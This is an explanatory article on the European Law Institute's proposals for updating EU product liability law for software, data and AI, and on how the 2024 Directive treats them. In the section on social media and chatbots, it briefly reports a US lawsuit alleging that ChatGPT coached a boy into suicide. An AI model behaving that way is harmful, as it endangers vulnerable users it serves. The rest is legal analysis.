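# The European Law Institute's proposals for updating EU product liability law for software, data and AI

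## The 1985 Directive and the European Law Institute's project

Product liability is the branch of private law that determines when the maker of a product must compensate the people it harms. Council Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 Directive) has set the European Union's rules for four decades, and Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the 2024 Directive) replaces it on 9 December 2026. Between January 2021 and December 2022, the European Law Institute (ELI), an independent body of lawyers and scholars based in Vienna, published four documents on how to rewrite the 1985 Directive for software, data and artificial intelligence, ranging from a short paper of principles to a complete draft directive with comments. Much of what the ELI proposed resembles what the EU later enacted. It is harder to tell how much the ELI influenced the result, because other bodies wanted many of the same changes and some had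 asked for them first.

### Liability without fault

In most claims for accidental injury, the victim has to show that somebody was careless. Strict liability drops that requirement. If a kettle's handle snaps and scalds the person pouring, the 1985 Directive requires that person to prove the injury, a defect in the kettle and a causal link between the two, but not what went wrong in the factory or who was to blame for it. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires proof of the same three things. Fault-based national law continues to apply alongside it. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the draft that became the new law (the Commission Proposal), notes that national law reaches more defendants and more kinds of loss, and often gives the victim more time to claim, but usually requires the victim to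 prove that the defendant was at fault.

The 1985 Directive limits strict liability in several ways. A product is defective only if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, so a kettle is not defective just because it boils slowly. The producer can also avoid liability by proving one of a short list of defences. One is that the defect probably did not exist when the producer put the product into circulation. Another, the development risk defence, is that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The Directive also excludes claims for property damage below a €500 threshold and ends all claims ten years after the product was put into circulation.

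Bernhard Koch, a professor of civil and comparative law at Innsbruck, reviewed the weaknesses of this scheme in the European Law Institute's *Newsletter* (2021). He thought the threshold and the ten-year limit needed review regardless of technological change. He traced the problems with digital goods to two expressions.

The first was "product", which the 1985 Directive defined by reference to "movables". In German law only corporeal objects count as things, so a German lawyer would read "movables" as excluding digital content. The Austrian civil code defines things much more broadly and would have included digital content, but the Austrian legislator added the word "corporeal" when it turned the directive into national law. The Commission had told a member of the European Parliament in 1988 that the directive covered software, but software then came on physical media, so the disk could be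 treated as the product. Koch took the 1988 answer to show that the law at least covered physical goods containing software, and he found the ELI's own paper too doubtful on this point. It remained unclear whether the software in such goods counted as a component, and whether the directive covered programs sold purely as downloads.

The other difficulty was the Directive's reliance on the moment a product was "put into circulation". The producer was liable only for defects that existed at that moment, and the court judged the product by the safety standard of that date. The reasoning was that producers control their goods only until they leave their hands. This suited the products of the 1980s, but it does not suit a device whose maker keeps altering it through updates, still less a program with no hardware attached. Koch gave the example of a smartphone that catches fire. The battery may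 have been faulty, the installed firmware badly designed, or the fault introduced by an update, and in each case the phone's producer would be liable. But an app from another company could also have overworked the processor until the phone overheated. The victim has to prove a defect without being able to tell which of these happened.

The European Commission had come to a similar view in its 2018 evaluation, which it summarised when it proposed the new law. It judged the 1985 Directive effective on the whole but listed three shortcomings: old definitions that were unclear when applied to software and smart devices, a heavy burden of proof for victims in complex cases, and excessive limits on claims.

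### Four documents and their authors

The European Law Institute (ELI) is a private non-profit association with no formal role in EU lawmaking. It was founded in 2011, after two academic initiatives for such a body joined forces, and the University of Vienna has hosted its secretariat ever since. In 2020 it launched a series of "Innovation Papers" intended to start discussion. According to its *ELI Innovation Paper Guiding Principles for Updating the Product Liability Directive*, papers in the series typically run to no more than ten pages, may be tentative and need not rest on comprehensive research.

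Christian Twigg-Flesner of the University of Warwick wrote the pilot paper in consultation with ELI members, and the ELI Council adopted it. Twigg-Flesner (2021), in *Guiding Principles for Updating the Product Liability Directive for the Digital Age*, took eleven pages to set out ten Guiding Principles. The European Law Institute's newsletter lists their subjects, in substance, as follows:

1. how people harmed by a defective product can seek compensation;
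2. the balance between protecting individuals and encouraging innovation and the use of digital technology;
3. the fit between the directive and related areas of law, as well as non-legal measures;
4. an updated definition of "product";
5. an updated notion of "producer";
6. an updated definition of "defect";
7. a revised notion of "damage", which might take in damage to digital elements and data;
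8. the burden of proof;
9. the defences open to the producer;
10. how to allocate the financial consequences of a successful claim.

The first three principles are aims, and the other seven correspond almost one to one to the operative provisions of the 1985 Directive. Koch read Principle 4 as expressly including data in the definition of "product" and Principle 7 as endorsing compensation for damaged data, although in the newsletter's list such compensation is only something to consider.

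The Commission opened a public consultation in autumn 2021, with one part on the 1985 Directive and another on AI. Koch led the group of seven that wrote the ELI's answer, the Consultation Response of January 2022. The other six were Jean-Sébastien Borghetti, Piotr Machnikowski, Pascal Pichonnaz, Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, Twigg-Flesner and Christiane Wendehorst. They later published it as a journal article, *Response of the European Law Institute to the Public Consultation*. Wendehorst had meanwhile drafted a tentative full text for a new directive, but the group left it out because they had no time to discuss it before the 10 January deadline.

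That text became the basis of the European Law Institute's *ELI Draft of a Revised Product Liability Directive* (2022) (the ELI Draft). The same seven people met again in spring 2022, now with Wendehorst as chair and with Koch and Borghetti leading the drafting as reporters. The ELI Council approved the result on 5 July 2022. Wendehorst had been ELI President when the Guiding Principles appeared. Pichonnaz held that office by January 2022, and the published draft lists Wendehorst as the institute's Scientific Director. In the announcement by the European Law Institute (2022), Wendehorst said that legal scholars "often tend to present their good ideas in the abstract", whereas the ELI also tries to show how they would look in practice.

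The drafters stated their ambitions more openly on the project's web page than in the executive summary. In the summary, they called the text very tentative and "merely intended as a toolbox and possible source of inspiration". According to the web page, the European Law Institute's *ELI Draft of a Revised Product Liability Directive*, the team would send its draft to the Commission "with a view to influencing its proposed reform in the field".

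The Commission published its own text on 28 September 2022, together with a separate proposal for an AI Liability Directive. The ELI team reconvened without Twigg-Flesner and responded article by article in *European Commission's Proposal for a Revised Product Liability Directive* (2023), known as the ELI Feedback. The ELI Council approved it on 1 December 2022, the ELI released it on 9 December, and the final version followed in January 2023. The ELI Feedback welcomes the Commission Proposal and the fact that calls for reform, including the ELI's own, "have been heard and acted upon". In June 2026 the ELI published a supplement to its draft on whether the new liability will extend to social media and AI chatbots.

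### Routes into the Commission

The ELI presented the Guiding Principles at a webinar on 23 February 2021. Mark Beamish, a legal and policy officer in DG GROW, the Commission's directorate-general for the internal market and industry, told the audience that the Commission had not yet committed itself to revising the Directive. The European Law Institute's *ELI Webinar on Guiding Principles for Updating the Product Liability Directive* (2021) reports that Beamish, speaking personally, saw a certain rationale for updating the law to reflect digital technology and modern supply chains.

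Beamish returned on 27 January 2022 to discuss the Consultation Response, this time with Dirk Staudenmayer, head of the contract law unit in DG JUST, the directorate-general for justice and consumers. The European Law Institute's *ELI Provides Experts with a Platform to Discuss AI and Product Liability* (2022) reports that the speakers discussed causation where AI contributes to harm, uses of AI so dangerous that they might call for strict liability, and the difference between reversing the burden of proof and presuming a breach of the duty of care. On its project page, the institute later called the two officials' feedback "very positive", but it did not identify which ideas they liked.

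The European Commission's *Adapting liability rules to the digital age and circular economy* (2021), the planning document for the reform, assigned product liability to a unit of DG GROW and liability for AI to a unit of DG JUST. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report accompanying the document Proposal for a Directive* (2022) appeared on DG GROW's website. Crediting the Commission Proposal to DG JUST alone therefore confuses it with the companion proposal on AI liability, and Beamish was the ELI's closer contact for the product liability file.

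The formal consultation, which involved more participants, ran for twelve weeks and drew 291 responses, according to a European Commission paper on the proposal's compliance with the principle of subsidiarity. Officials also held workshops and had a consultant interview stakeholders. They submitted their draft impact assessment on 7 March 2022, according to *Revision of the Product Liability Directive* (2022), an opinion by the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal quality-control body. The ELI Council approved the ELI Draft four months later. An impact assessment compares policy options and selects a preferred one, so officials had probably set out the broad choices by then. The Board sent the assessment back for revision, however, and the ELI Draft could still have affected the wording of individual articles. The Guiding Principles and the Consultation Response are more likely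 to have influenced the larger choices.

Koch was also a personal link to the Commission, as a member of its expert group on liability and new technologies, whose work preceded all four ELI documents.

### Others who asked for the same things

The Commission set up that expert group in 2018. As Dogan (2024) explains, it had two formations, one to advise on how the 1985 Directive applied to traditional products and new technologies, and the other to draw up principles for adapting the law to new technologies. The second reported in 2019, in *Liability for artificial intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*. The European Law Institute lists a range of suggestions from the 2019 report among the features of its draft, including those on the burden of proof and on products that form a single technological or commercial unit. Where the ELI Draft and the Commission Proposal agree, both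 may therefore be following the expert group, which complicates any claim that one influenced the other.

In the explanatory memorandum to its proposal, the European Commission cited its 2018 evaluation, its 2020 White Paper on AI with the accompanying report on liability, the expert group's report and the European Parliament's resolution of 20 October 2020 on civil liability for AI. It wrote that the proposal "responds in large part" to Parliament's calls. It did not mention the ELI. Officials can use a paper without citing it, but anyone who wants to show that the ELI influenced the Commission has to rely on the texts themselves.

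Consumer organisations were early too. BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer associations, published its position paper, BEUC's *Product liability 2.0* (2020), in May 2020, eight months before the Guiding Principles. Monique Goyens, its Director General, repeated the main demands in the European Law Institute's newsletter:

- digital content and services should count as products;
- the burden of proof should shift to the defendant;
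- the €500 threshold should go;
- online marketplaces should be liable in some circumstances;
- liability should continue after a product reaches the market;
- the development risk defence should end;
- victims should recover for immaterial damage and for pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury or from damage to property or data.

The EU accepted some of BEUC's proposals and rejected others, including the general reversal of the burden of proof. A BEUC staff member also sat on the advisory committee for the ELI Draft, alongside representatives of insurers, personal injury lawyers and Europe's bar associations.

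### Adoption and transposition

The Council and Parliament agreed on a compromise text in January 2024. Parliament voted for it on 12 March and the Council on 10 October, according to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) records that the text went through Parliament's corrigendum procedure on 17 September. The directive is dated 23 October 2024.

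As first published, the 2024 Directive applied to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 Directive continued to govern those from before that date. Neither covered a product launched on 9 December itself. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025), which appeared in the Official Journal on 7 May 2026, changed "after 9 December" to "after 8 December". The new rules therefore cover products that reach the market from 9 December 2026 onwards. Products already on sale before then, including software, stay under the 1985 Directive, and both regimes will apply for years.

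Member states must also pass legislation to implement a directive, and most are late or close to being late. In late summer 2026, the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three that had finished: Hungary, whose parliament acted in December 2025, and Lithuania and Croatia, which followed in June and July 2026. Twelve more had draft legislation, seven had taken first steps, and the firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Since then, Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced a Bundestag vote for 8 October, and a press release from the governing coalition, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirmed that the German bill had passed.

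Austria is further behind. Consultation on its bill closed on 12 November, but as of 4 December the government had still not introduced a bill in parliament, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. The delay matters because a directive binds member states and does not by itself give a victim a claim against a private company. Until Austria legislates, its courts will still have to apply a statute that defines products as tangible when they hear claims over downloaded programs.

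## What counts as a product and who is liable for it

In Guiding Principle 4, the ELI proposed a wider definition of "product" to address the doubt over downloaded programs. The definition would cover goods combined with digital elements, as well as digital content and certain digital services supplied on their own. In Guiding Principle 5, the ELI proposed a longer list of liable businesses to match the range of companies that now supply such products. The EU accepted most of the substance of Principle 4 but used the word "software" instead of the ELI's terms, which has left it uncertain whether social media and some other online services count as products.

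### Goods that depend on software

It was unclear whom a victim could sue when software installed in physical goods caused harm. Koch, Borghetti and colleagues (2022), in *European Commission's Public Consultation on Civil Liability* (the Consultation Response), wanted the law to confirm that the software's developer is directly liable as the maker of a component. They also argued that a product's manufacturer should be liable for essential software supplied by another company. For example, if a smart watch works only with an app the buyer has to download, and a flaw in the app causes harm, the victim should be able to sue the watchmaker. The watchmaker could then recover the money from the app's developer, with which it usually has a contract.

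The ELI Draft adapts its definition of a "digital element" from EU sales law. The Digital Content Directive (EU) 2019/770, which gives consumers rights when digital content or services are faulty, treats software as part of the goods if the goods cannot perform their functions without it. In sales law the contract determines which functions the buyer can expect, but product liability also protects people who have no contract, so the ELI Draft refers instead to the functions that the producer ascribes to the item. Under this test, a phone's operating system is a digital element, while a banking app that the owner installs later is a digital product in its own right, with its own producer.

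The European Law Institute's proposals define a "component", which the 1985 Directive left undefined, as any raw material or product incorporated into or coupled with a finished product.

### Why the ELI Draft borrowed its terms

Treating purely digital things as products was the larger step. Koch and colleagues thought it inconsistent to recognise software as a component but not as a product when sold separately, since an app can also lead to injury or property damage. They conceded that "digital content" is a very broad term, and suggested the law could cover only functional content, meaning software and apps.

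The ELI Draft defines a "digital product" without that limit, as any digital content or digital service within the scope of the Digital Content Directive. Under that directive, digital content means data produced and supplied in digital form, including e-books and music files. Digital services include cloud storage and social networks. The ELI Draft uses these definitions so that the terms would mean the same thing across EU law, and so that a Court of Justice ruling on their meaning in one directive would also apply to the other.

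The European Law Institute's draft directive includes digital services because these are often hard to tell apart from digital content. The digital element in a physical product can also be a service, so a directive that covered such products could not leave digital services out. The draft excludes all other services. The 1985 Directive had never applied to them, an earlier attempt at a directive on the liability of service suppliers had failed, and the drafters thought that services raised different issues. They also relied on *Krone*, a 2021 judgment in which the Court of Justice refused to apply product liability to harmful advice in a newspaper. By the same logic, a lawyer who sends a client a memo as a digital file provides a service and is not a producer.

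The team discussed naming AI systems separately but decided that this would add nothing of substance, because digital content already includes them. Not naming them separately also helps victims, who do not have to prove that a program meets a legal definition of AI.

### "Software" in the Commission Proposal and the 2024 Directive

The Commission's proposal kept movables and electricity from the 1985 Directive's definition of a product and added software and digital manufacturing files, the templates that a machine such as a 3D printer uses to make a physical object. The European Law Institute welcomed the inclusion of software but questioned the absence of other digital content, some of which may be functionally equivalent to software even though it performs no task by itself. It also wanted the text to mention software as a service, where the customer subscribes to a program that runs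 at least partly on the provider's servers. It argued that whether someone subscribed to the program or bought it makes no difference to a victim. It regretted that the proposal did not address waste or products derived from the human body, such as blood and tissue.

The 2024 Directive makes clear that software supplied by subscription is a product. Under recital 13, software counts as a product "irrespective of the mode of its supply or usage", whether it is stored on a device, runs in the cloud or is supplied as a service. The European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a directive on liability for defective products* had proposed similar wording for another recital. Recital 13 also lists AI systems as an example of software, but the definition of a product has no separate category for them.

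Most other digital content does not count as a product. Information is not a product, and the recital excludes the content of media files and e-books as well as mere source code. The EU's position is thus close to covering only functional content, an option that Koch and colleagues raised in January 2022 but the ELI Draft did not adopt.

The ELI had asked the Commission to make clear that raw materials are components, and the 2024 Directive does so. Its definition of "component" also includes a "related service", meaning a digital service without which the product could not perform one or more of its functions, provided that the manufacturer controls it. In one respect this goes further than the ELI had advised. Koch and colleagues did not want the maker of a navigation device to be liable for the map data supplied to it, partly because customers could usually rely on a contract with the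 data provider. Recital 17 of the Directive, however, gives the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as an example of a related service.

### The industry's objection and the exception for open source

During the final negotiations, CCIA Europe (2023), a trade association for technology companies, objected that supporters of the reform were describing the inclusion of software as a mere clarification. It said that covering software was new, would extend the directive to new situations, and would raise insurance costs for both software developers and producers whose goods contain software.

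CCIA Europe had reason to call the inclusion of wholly digital products new, since Koch and colleagues themselves described it as "a further extension". At the European Law Institute's webinar in February 2021, Piotr Machnikowski, later one of the drafters, had also questioned whether strict liability suited intangible goods.

The ELI answered on the merits with the argument from consistency. In discussing AI, Koch and colleagues added that the ordinary limits of product liability would still apply, so a victim would have to prove a defect and could not recover pure economic loss. These limits reduce a developer's exposure, but they do not show how much premiums will rise. Parliament did not agree to leave software out. It adopted its position by 543 votes to 6, with 58 abstentions, according to Parltrack's *2022/0302(COD) Liability for defective products*.

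The 2024 Directive exempts free and open-source software, whose code anyone may use, change and share, if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The Commission's proposal had put this exception only in a recital, as the think tank cep's *Product Liability* noted, but the Directive puts it in Article 2(2), where it is binding. If a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, the manufacturer is liable for the software's defects, not the volunteers who wrote it.

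The ELI Draft has no exception for open-source software, but it might still have shielded most volunteers from liability. It applies only to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays for them.

### Social media and AI chatbots

The 2024 Directive covers software as a service but not services as such, so courts will have to distinguish the two. Lawsuits in the United States suggest the kind of case that will raise the question. In one, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for the design of their platforms and for failing to warn of the risks. In another, the parents of a boy who killed himself allege that ChatGPT coached him into it. The European Law Institute's supplement of 22 June 2026, *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime*, considers whether the directive could support similar claims in Europe.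 It concludes that the directive covers at least some of these offerings and identifies three ways to reach that conclusion, but leaves the final decision to the Court of Justice.

The most direct is to treat the offering itself as software on the market. For the ELI, this depends on who is mainly using the software. Someone who buys a car uses it as a product, whereas a taxi passenger receives a service from a company that uses the car. To apply the comparison to software, the ELI proposes four questions:

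1. Who chooses this software over other means of doing the job?
2. Who decides when and how often to run it?
3. Who enters the prompts or other input?
4. Who is primarily responsible for checking the output?

For a companion chatbot, the answer to each of these questions is the consumer, so the ELI classifies the chatbot as a product. It takes the same view of an app that tells people from a photo whether a mole needs a doctor's attention. If a hospital uses an AI system to look for cancer, the system is a product when the patient sues its developer, but the hospital's reading of the result is a service.

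Social media is harder to classify because users choose when to open the app, but the platform's software selects what they see. The ELI accepts that content moderation may be part of a service, so it suggests looking at the software behind the service. In *Veedfald* (2001), a hospital had produced a defective fluid for use in a transplant at another hospital under the same authority. The Court of Justice held that the fluid had entered circulation although nobody had marketed it. The 2024 Directive similarly covers manufacturers who make a product for their own use, so a platform that wrote its own moderation system could be liable as the system's manufacturer. The ELI warns that the Court might not extend *Veedfald* to software so closely tied to a service.

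The remaining argument is that the platform behind the app on the user's phone might count as a related service and therefore as a component of the app, which is clearly software. The ELI itself wonders whether this is "too far-fetched". It does look strained, because it treats the company's main offering as an accessory to the app used to open it.

The information that software displays is not a product, even when the software is. The ELI gives the example of a user's post that recommends a horseradish poultice for a skin disease but says to leave it on for eight hours instead of eight minutes. A platform that merely displays the post is in the position of a book publisher. If the platform's AI generates the faulty recipe, or has wrongly learned to pick the version with the longest treatment time, the way the software works causes the injury, and product liability can apply. In the ELI's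 view, this distinction also avoids conflict with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which limits liability for hosting other people's content.

The ELI Draft would have made much of this reasoning unnecessary, because its definition of a digital product includes digital services. *ELI Webinar on Product Liability and Digital Harms* (2026), the European Law Institute's report on an event held that July, likewise attributes the open questions to the directive's use of "software" instead of the established terms. A claimant who succeeds on those questions must still show a recognised kind of harm, a defect and causation.

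### The ELI Draft's order of liability

To determine which of the businesses behind a product a victim can sue, the ELI Draft starts with the producer of the finished product. This includes a company that develops the product, one that has it made and sells it under its own name, and one that fully refurbishes it. A designer who does not produce a finished product or a component is not a producer.

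The maker of a defective component is also liable if the victim shows both that the component's defect made the product defective and that the product's defect caused the harm. The component maker is not liable if the real cause was the design of the finished product or the instructions of its producer. If a phone's faulty battery catches fire and injures a bystander, the bystander can claim from both the phone's producer and the battery's.

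When the producer is outside the EU, the importer is also liable, and so is the authorised representative, a person in the EU whom the producer has appointed to deal with product safety law. The victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

If there is no importer or representative, or the victim cannot identify one, an online marketplace may be liable. It is liable only if the way it presents the product would lead a consumer to believe that the marketplace itself, or a trader under its control, is the supplier. The drafters took this condition from the proposed Digital Services Act. A marketplace is therefore not liable at this stage if it makes clear that an independent trader is selling the product. In 2020 BEUC had asked for a broader rule that would make marketplaces liable as suppliers if any one of several conditions held, for example if nobody could identify the producer. Koch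 and colleagues had also considered a broader rule, based on the ELI's earlier model rules for platforms with a "predominant influence" over suppliers, at least where a marketplace enables people to import goods from outside the EU.

A distributor, such as a shop, is liable as if it were the producer only if the victim cannot identify any of the businesses above. It can avoid liability by naming one of them, or its own supplier, within a reasonable time.

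### Platforms and fulfilment companies

The Commission Proposal added the fulfilment service provider to the order of strictly liable parties. This is a company that performs at least two of the tasks of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching goods that it does not own. The ELI Draft had defined such companies but left them out of its order of strict liability. The ELI Feedback accepted them as possible defendants but said they should rank below platforms.

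| Step | Commission Proposal | ELI Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manufacturer of the product or of a defective component | The same |
| 2 | Importer and authorised representative, if the manufacturer is outside the EU | The same |
| 3 | Fulfilment service provider | Online platform that appears to be the supplier |
| 4 | Distributor, or online platform that appears to be the supplier, if it cannot name a responsible business or its own supplier within a month | Fulfilment service provider with close links to the manufacturer |
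| 5 | – | Distributor, on the Commission's terms |

The ELI argued that platforms are better able than fulfilment companies to identify the manufacturer and to arrange in advance who will bear the cost of a claim. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to keep records of their traders, while a fulfilment company may not know what is in the boxes it handles. A platform that appears to be the supplier also earns the buyer's trust, and the ELI thought it should be liable like an importer. Under the Commission's ranking of liable parties, the same platform could avoid liability by naming someone else. The ELI would have held fulfilment companies liable only if they had a lasting relationship with the manufacturer and in effect acted as its "long arm" in the EU.

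The ranking matters most when the platform and the warehouse belong to different companies. A platform that also stores and ships the goods is itself a fulfilment service provider, and the Commission's ranking already covers it in that role.

Article 8 of the 2024 Directive keeps the Commission's ranking. Fulfilment companies still come before platforms, and platforms are liable on the same terms as distributors if they appear to be the supplier. The Directive does correct a drafting error that the ELI had noticed. The Commission had defined importers and representatives as persons established in the EU, but made fulfilment companies liable only where neither was established there, which by definition could never happen. The final text makes fulfilment companies liable where there is no importer established in the EU and no authorised representative.

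### Refurbished and modified products

Koch and colleagues distinguished refurbishment from repair. A repaired product normally goes back to the person who ordered the repair, who has a contract to rely on and can compare the product's condition before and after. A refurbished product goes to a new buyer, who trusts the refurbisher much as the buyer of a new product trusts its manufacturer. They therefore wanted refurbishers to be liable as producers, even for defects that were already in the original product. The ELI Draft did this by including anyone who "fully refurbishes" a product in the definition of producer.

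The Commission instead chose to treat a person who modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control as its manufacturer if the modification counts as substantial under product safety rules. The ELI doubted that this would cover refurbishment, because refurbishing a car aims to restore its original condition, whereas tuning it aims to change its performance. It asked for an explicit rule on refurbishers. By then it had also softened its position on defects that existed before refurbishment, and suggested a separate defence that would distinguish them from defects introduced during refurbishment.

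The ELI was also worried about repair shops, because the Commission's wording did not make clear whether someone who modified a product and returned it to its owner would become a manufacturer. The ELI proposed that the person should count as one only if they also placed the modified product on the market or put it into service, and Article 8(2) of the 2024 Directive contains a condition to that effect. The directive has no separate rule for refurbishers. A company that restores old phones to their original condition and sells them is liable as a manufacturer if it puts its own brand on them or if a court finds that its work was a substantial modification. Otherwise it is only a distributor, and can avoid liability by naming the manufacturer or its own supplier in time.

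## When a product is defective and which harms are compensated

A business on the list of liable parties owes compensation only if the victim shows that the product was defective and that the defect caused a kind of harm the law recognises. In Guiding Principles 6, 7 and 9, the ELI called for changes to the rules on defect, damage and defences. The 2024 Directive comes close to what the ELI wanted on updates and learning systems, but it protects data less well than the ELI Draft would have and does not cover data leaks at all.

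### Two ways to be defective

Courts applying the 1985 Directive's safety test had to consider the product's presentation, its foreseeable uses and when it went into circulation. Koch and colleagues thought these factors did not fit products that need regular updates.

The European Law Institute's draft gives the victim two ways to establish a defect. The first is to show a manufacturing defect, meaning that the product is less safe than its design specifies. If a car leaves the factory with a loose brake line, the court compares the car with its design and does not have to judge whether the design was good.

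The second route is to show that the product is less safe than a person is entitled to expect. Victims need this route when the producer made the product as designed but the design or instructions are at fault. The standard is objective because some people have unrealistic expectations, and a law that enforced them could drive useful products off the market. Product safety law helps set the standard. A product that breaches legal safety requirements is defective, but compliance does not protect the producer from liability, since those requirements may be outdated or incomplete.

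The draft also lists factors for the court to consider. Four of them matter most for digital products:

- the foreseeable effects of other products, including connected ones;
- the security features needed against outside interference, such as hacking;
- the product's ability to evolve, learn and predict;
- the people at risk, especially children, older people and people with disabilities.

For a connected oven, a court would ask whether a faulty voice assistant or a hacker could switch it on while nobody is at home. The proposals go further for products that learn, treating them as defective if their design allows them to acquire dangerous properties later.

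### The ELI's objections to the Commission's list

Under the Commission Proposal, courts would also have to consider connected products, cybersecurity requirements and a product's ability to learn. The European Law Institute called the Proposal's definition of defect correct and a step forward, but raised three objections.

The ELI was concerned that the Commission's proposal had no separate rule for manufacturing defects. It also questioned the inclusion of safety interventions by authorities or businesses, which it understood to mean recalls, in the list of factors for assessing defectiveness. The ELI thought a recall might help to prove a defect but should not set the standard of safety. It also feared that manufacturers would hesitate to recall products voluntarily if courts could infer a defect from the recall.

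The ELI's third objection was about vulnerable users. The Commission had changed "a person" to "the public at large", which made the standard more clearly objective, but it also told courts to consider the "specific expectations" of the intended users. Small children have few expectations about safety and take little care, which is why their toys have to be safer than other products. The ELI wanted the standard to be based on the objective needs of such users.

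The 2024 Directive adopts this last point. It refers to the "specific needs" of the intended group of users, restores the words "a person" and mentions "the public at large" only in a recital. It also treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that EU or national law requires. The other two objections had less effect. The Directive lists recalls among the relevant circumstances, but under a recital, a recall alone does not create a presumption of defectiveness. The Directive contains no separate test for manufacturing defects. This should rarely change the result, since a car with a loose brake line fails the general test too. It could matter if a helmet is designed to withstand far more than the public expects, but one badly made example offers only ordinary protection.

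The general test will be difficult to apply to software. The European Law Institute pointed out in its 2026 supplement that a defect in a traditional product is an exception, whereas errors in software are constant and largely unavoidable. A harmful error therefore does not automatically make a program defective. A court can judge the program by how it behaves, without inspecting the code or comparing it with a hypothetical correct version. National courts will have to decide, for example, how often an app that assesses skin lesions may be wrong. Whether they may weigh the risk against the cost of making the product safer will remain in dispute until the Court of Justice rules. A product that is otherwise unsafe is still defective if it carries warnings. According to a recital, a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

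### Updates and the moment of sale

Suppose a company sold a robot mower in 2020 and sent out an update in 2022 that made the blades keep spinning when someone lifted the machine. Under the 1985 Directive, the company could argue in its defence that the mower was safe when it went into circulation and that the defect arose later, even though the company's own update caused it.

In the European Law Institute's newsletter in 2021, Koch proposed that the reference point should instead be the moment when the producer last influenced the product. The court would presume that the defect came either from the product's original state or from a later update, unless the producer proved otherwise. The Consultation Response turned this idea into an amendment, under which the defence would apply only if the defect probably did not exist when the producer, or an affiliated provider, supplied the latest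 update.

In the ELI Draft, the producer has to prove three things about the defect:

1. It did not exist when the producer made the product available.
2. It did not originate in an authorised update.
3. It did not result from the producer's failure to supply an update that safety law required.

The mower's producer would fail on the second point. If another company had sold unofficial software for the mower without the producer's consent, that company would be liable as the producer of a separate digital product. The draft also omits the word "probable" from the old defence, which seems to make the defence harder to prove. In their comments, however, the drafters describe the reference to updates as the only necessary change.

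The Commission based its proposal on the manufacturer's control instead. A manufacturer could not defend itself by arguing that the defect arose after sale if the cause was software, a related service or a missing safety update within its control. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, argues in *Next Generation EU Product Liability* (2024) that this reflects a general principle: liability should follow control over risk.

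The two approaches differ most when an update is missing. Suppose the mower's encryption was sound at the time of sale, but hackers later find a way to break it and the manufacturer does nothing. Under the ELI Draft, the manufacturer loses the defence only if safety law required an update. Under the Commission Proposal, it loses the defence if the mower needed the update to stay safe and the matter was within the manufacturer's control. The ELI's rule is easier for a business to predict, but it leaves victims without help when safety law does not require an update.

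The 2024 Directive keeps the Commission's approach and extends the definition of control to manufacturers that can supply updates, directly or through someone else. A recital makes an exception for owners who fail to install a safety update the manufacturer supplied. The European Law Institute links the rule to the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to provide security updates. For many connected products, the ELI Draft's test would now give the same result.

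If a product becomes dangerous because its manufacturer designed it to keep learning, the manufacturer cannot argue that the defect did not exist at the time of sale.

The final text keeps the old rule that a product is not defective merely because a better one appears later. Koch and colleagues doubted that this rule could still work for products that receive regular updates. The Commission nevertheless extended it to updates and upgrades, as does the final text, so an improved version does not by itself prove that the previous one was defective.

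### The development risk defence

The ELI never fully supported the development risk defence, which protects producers from liability for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time. In the Guiding Principles, it asked the EU to reconsider the scope of the defence for digital products and AI if the EU kept it. Koch and colleagues questioned whether to keep the defence "at all".

The ELI Draft nonetheless included a version of the defence, which would apply if the defect "could not have been discovered" with the knowledge available when the business supplied the product or the last authorised update. A company that updates its software every month would therefore have to keep up with research just as often. The ELI Draft also called for a more precise definition of available knowledge, now that so much of it is online.

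The Commission instead referred to the "objective state" of knowledge, which the European Law Institute (ELI) considered a very slight improvement. In a 1997 case before the Court of Justice, Advocate General Tesauro had contrasted American research in an international journal with a study by an academic in Manchuria, published in Chinese in a local journal, which a producer could hardly have been expected to find. The ELI replied that a search engine would now find the study and translate it automatically, so manufacturers need to know how much searching the law requires.

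The ELI also asked why only manufacturers could use the development risk defence. An importer has to pay the victim and then recover the money from the manufacturer, so it should be able to raise the same defences. The 2024 Directive no longer limits the defence to manufacturers. It keeps the phrase "objective state", which a recital explains as the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the particular business knew.

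The ELI objected most strongly to the Commission Proposal's removal of member states' option to exclude the development risk defence, which the 1985 Directive had allowed. Finland, France, Luxembourg and Spain would have had to introduce the defence or extend it to all products, which the ELI found "inexplicable". Article 18 of the 2024 Directive restores much of the option. Member states may keep existing rules that exclude the defence if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also adopt new exclusions for specific categories of products if these are proportionate and serve a public interest.

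### Injury and psychological harm

The first of the four kinds of harm in the ELI Draft is death and personal injury, which expressly includes psychological damage. The injury must have led to a recognised illness or be likely to do so. The draft thus covers a person who has contracted HIV but has not yet fallen ill, and a patient whose defective defibrillator still works but must be removed. It does not cover someone who sincerely fears illness from magnetic waves if no convincing scientific evidence supports the fear.

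Both the Commission Proposal and the 2024 Directive require psychological harm to be "medically recognised". A recital to the Directive adds that a medical professional must have certified the harm and that it must affect the victim's general state of health. According to the European Law Institute, this requirement may exclude harm that some national laws cover. Claimants in the American lawsuits against social media companies allege depression and anxiety. Under these rules, diagnosed depression could count as damage, but anxious feelings that fall short of a medical condition could not.

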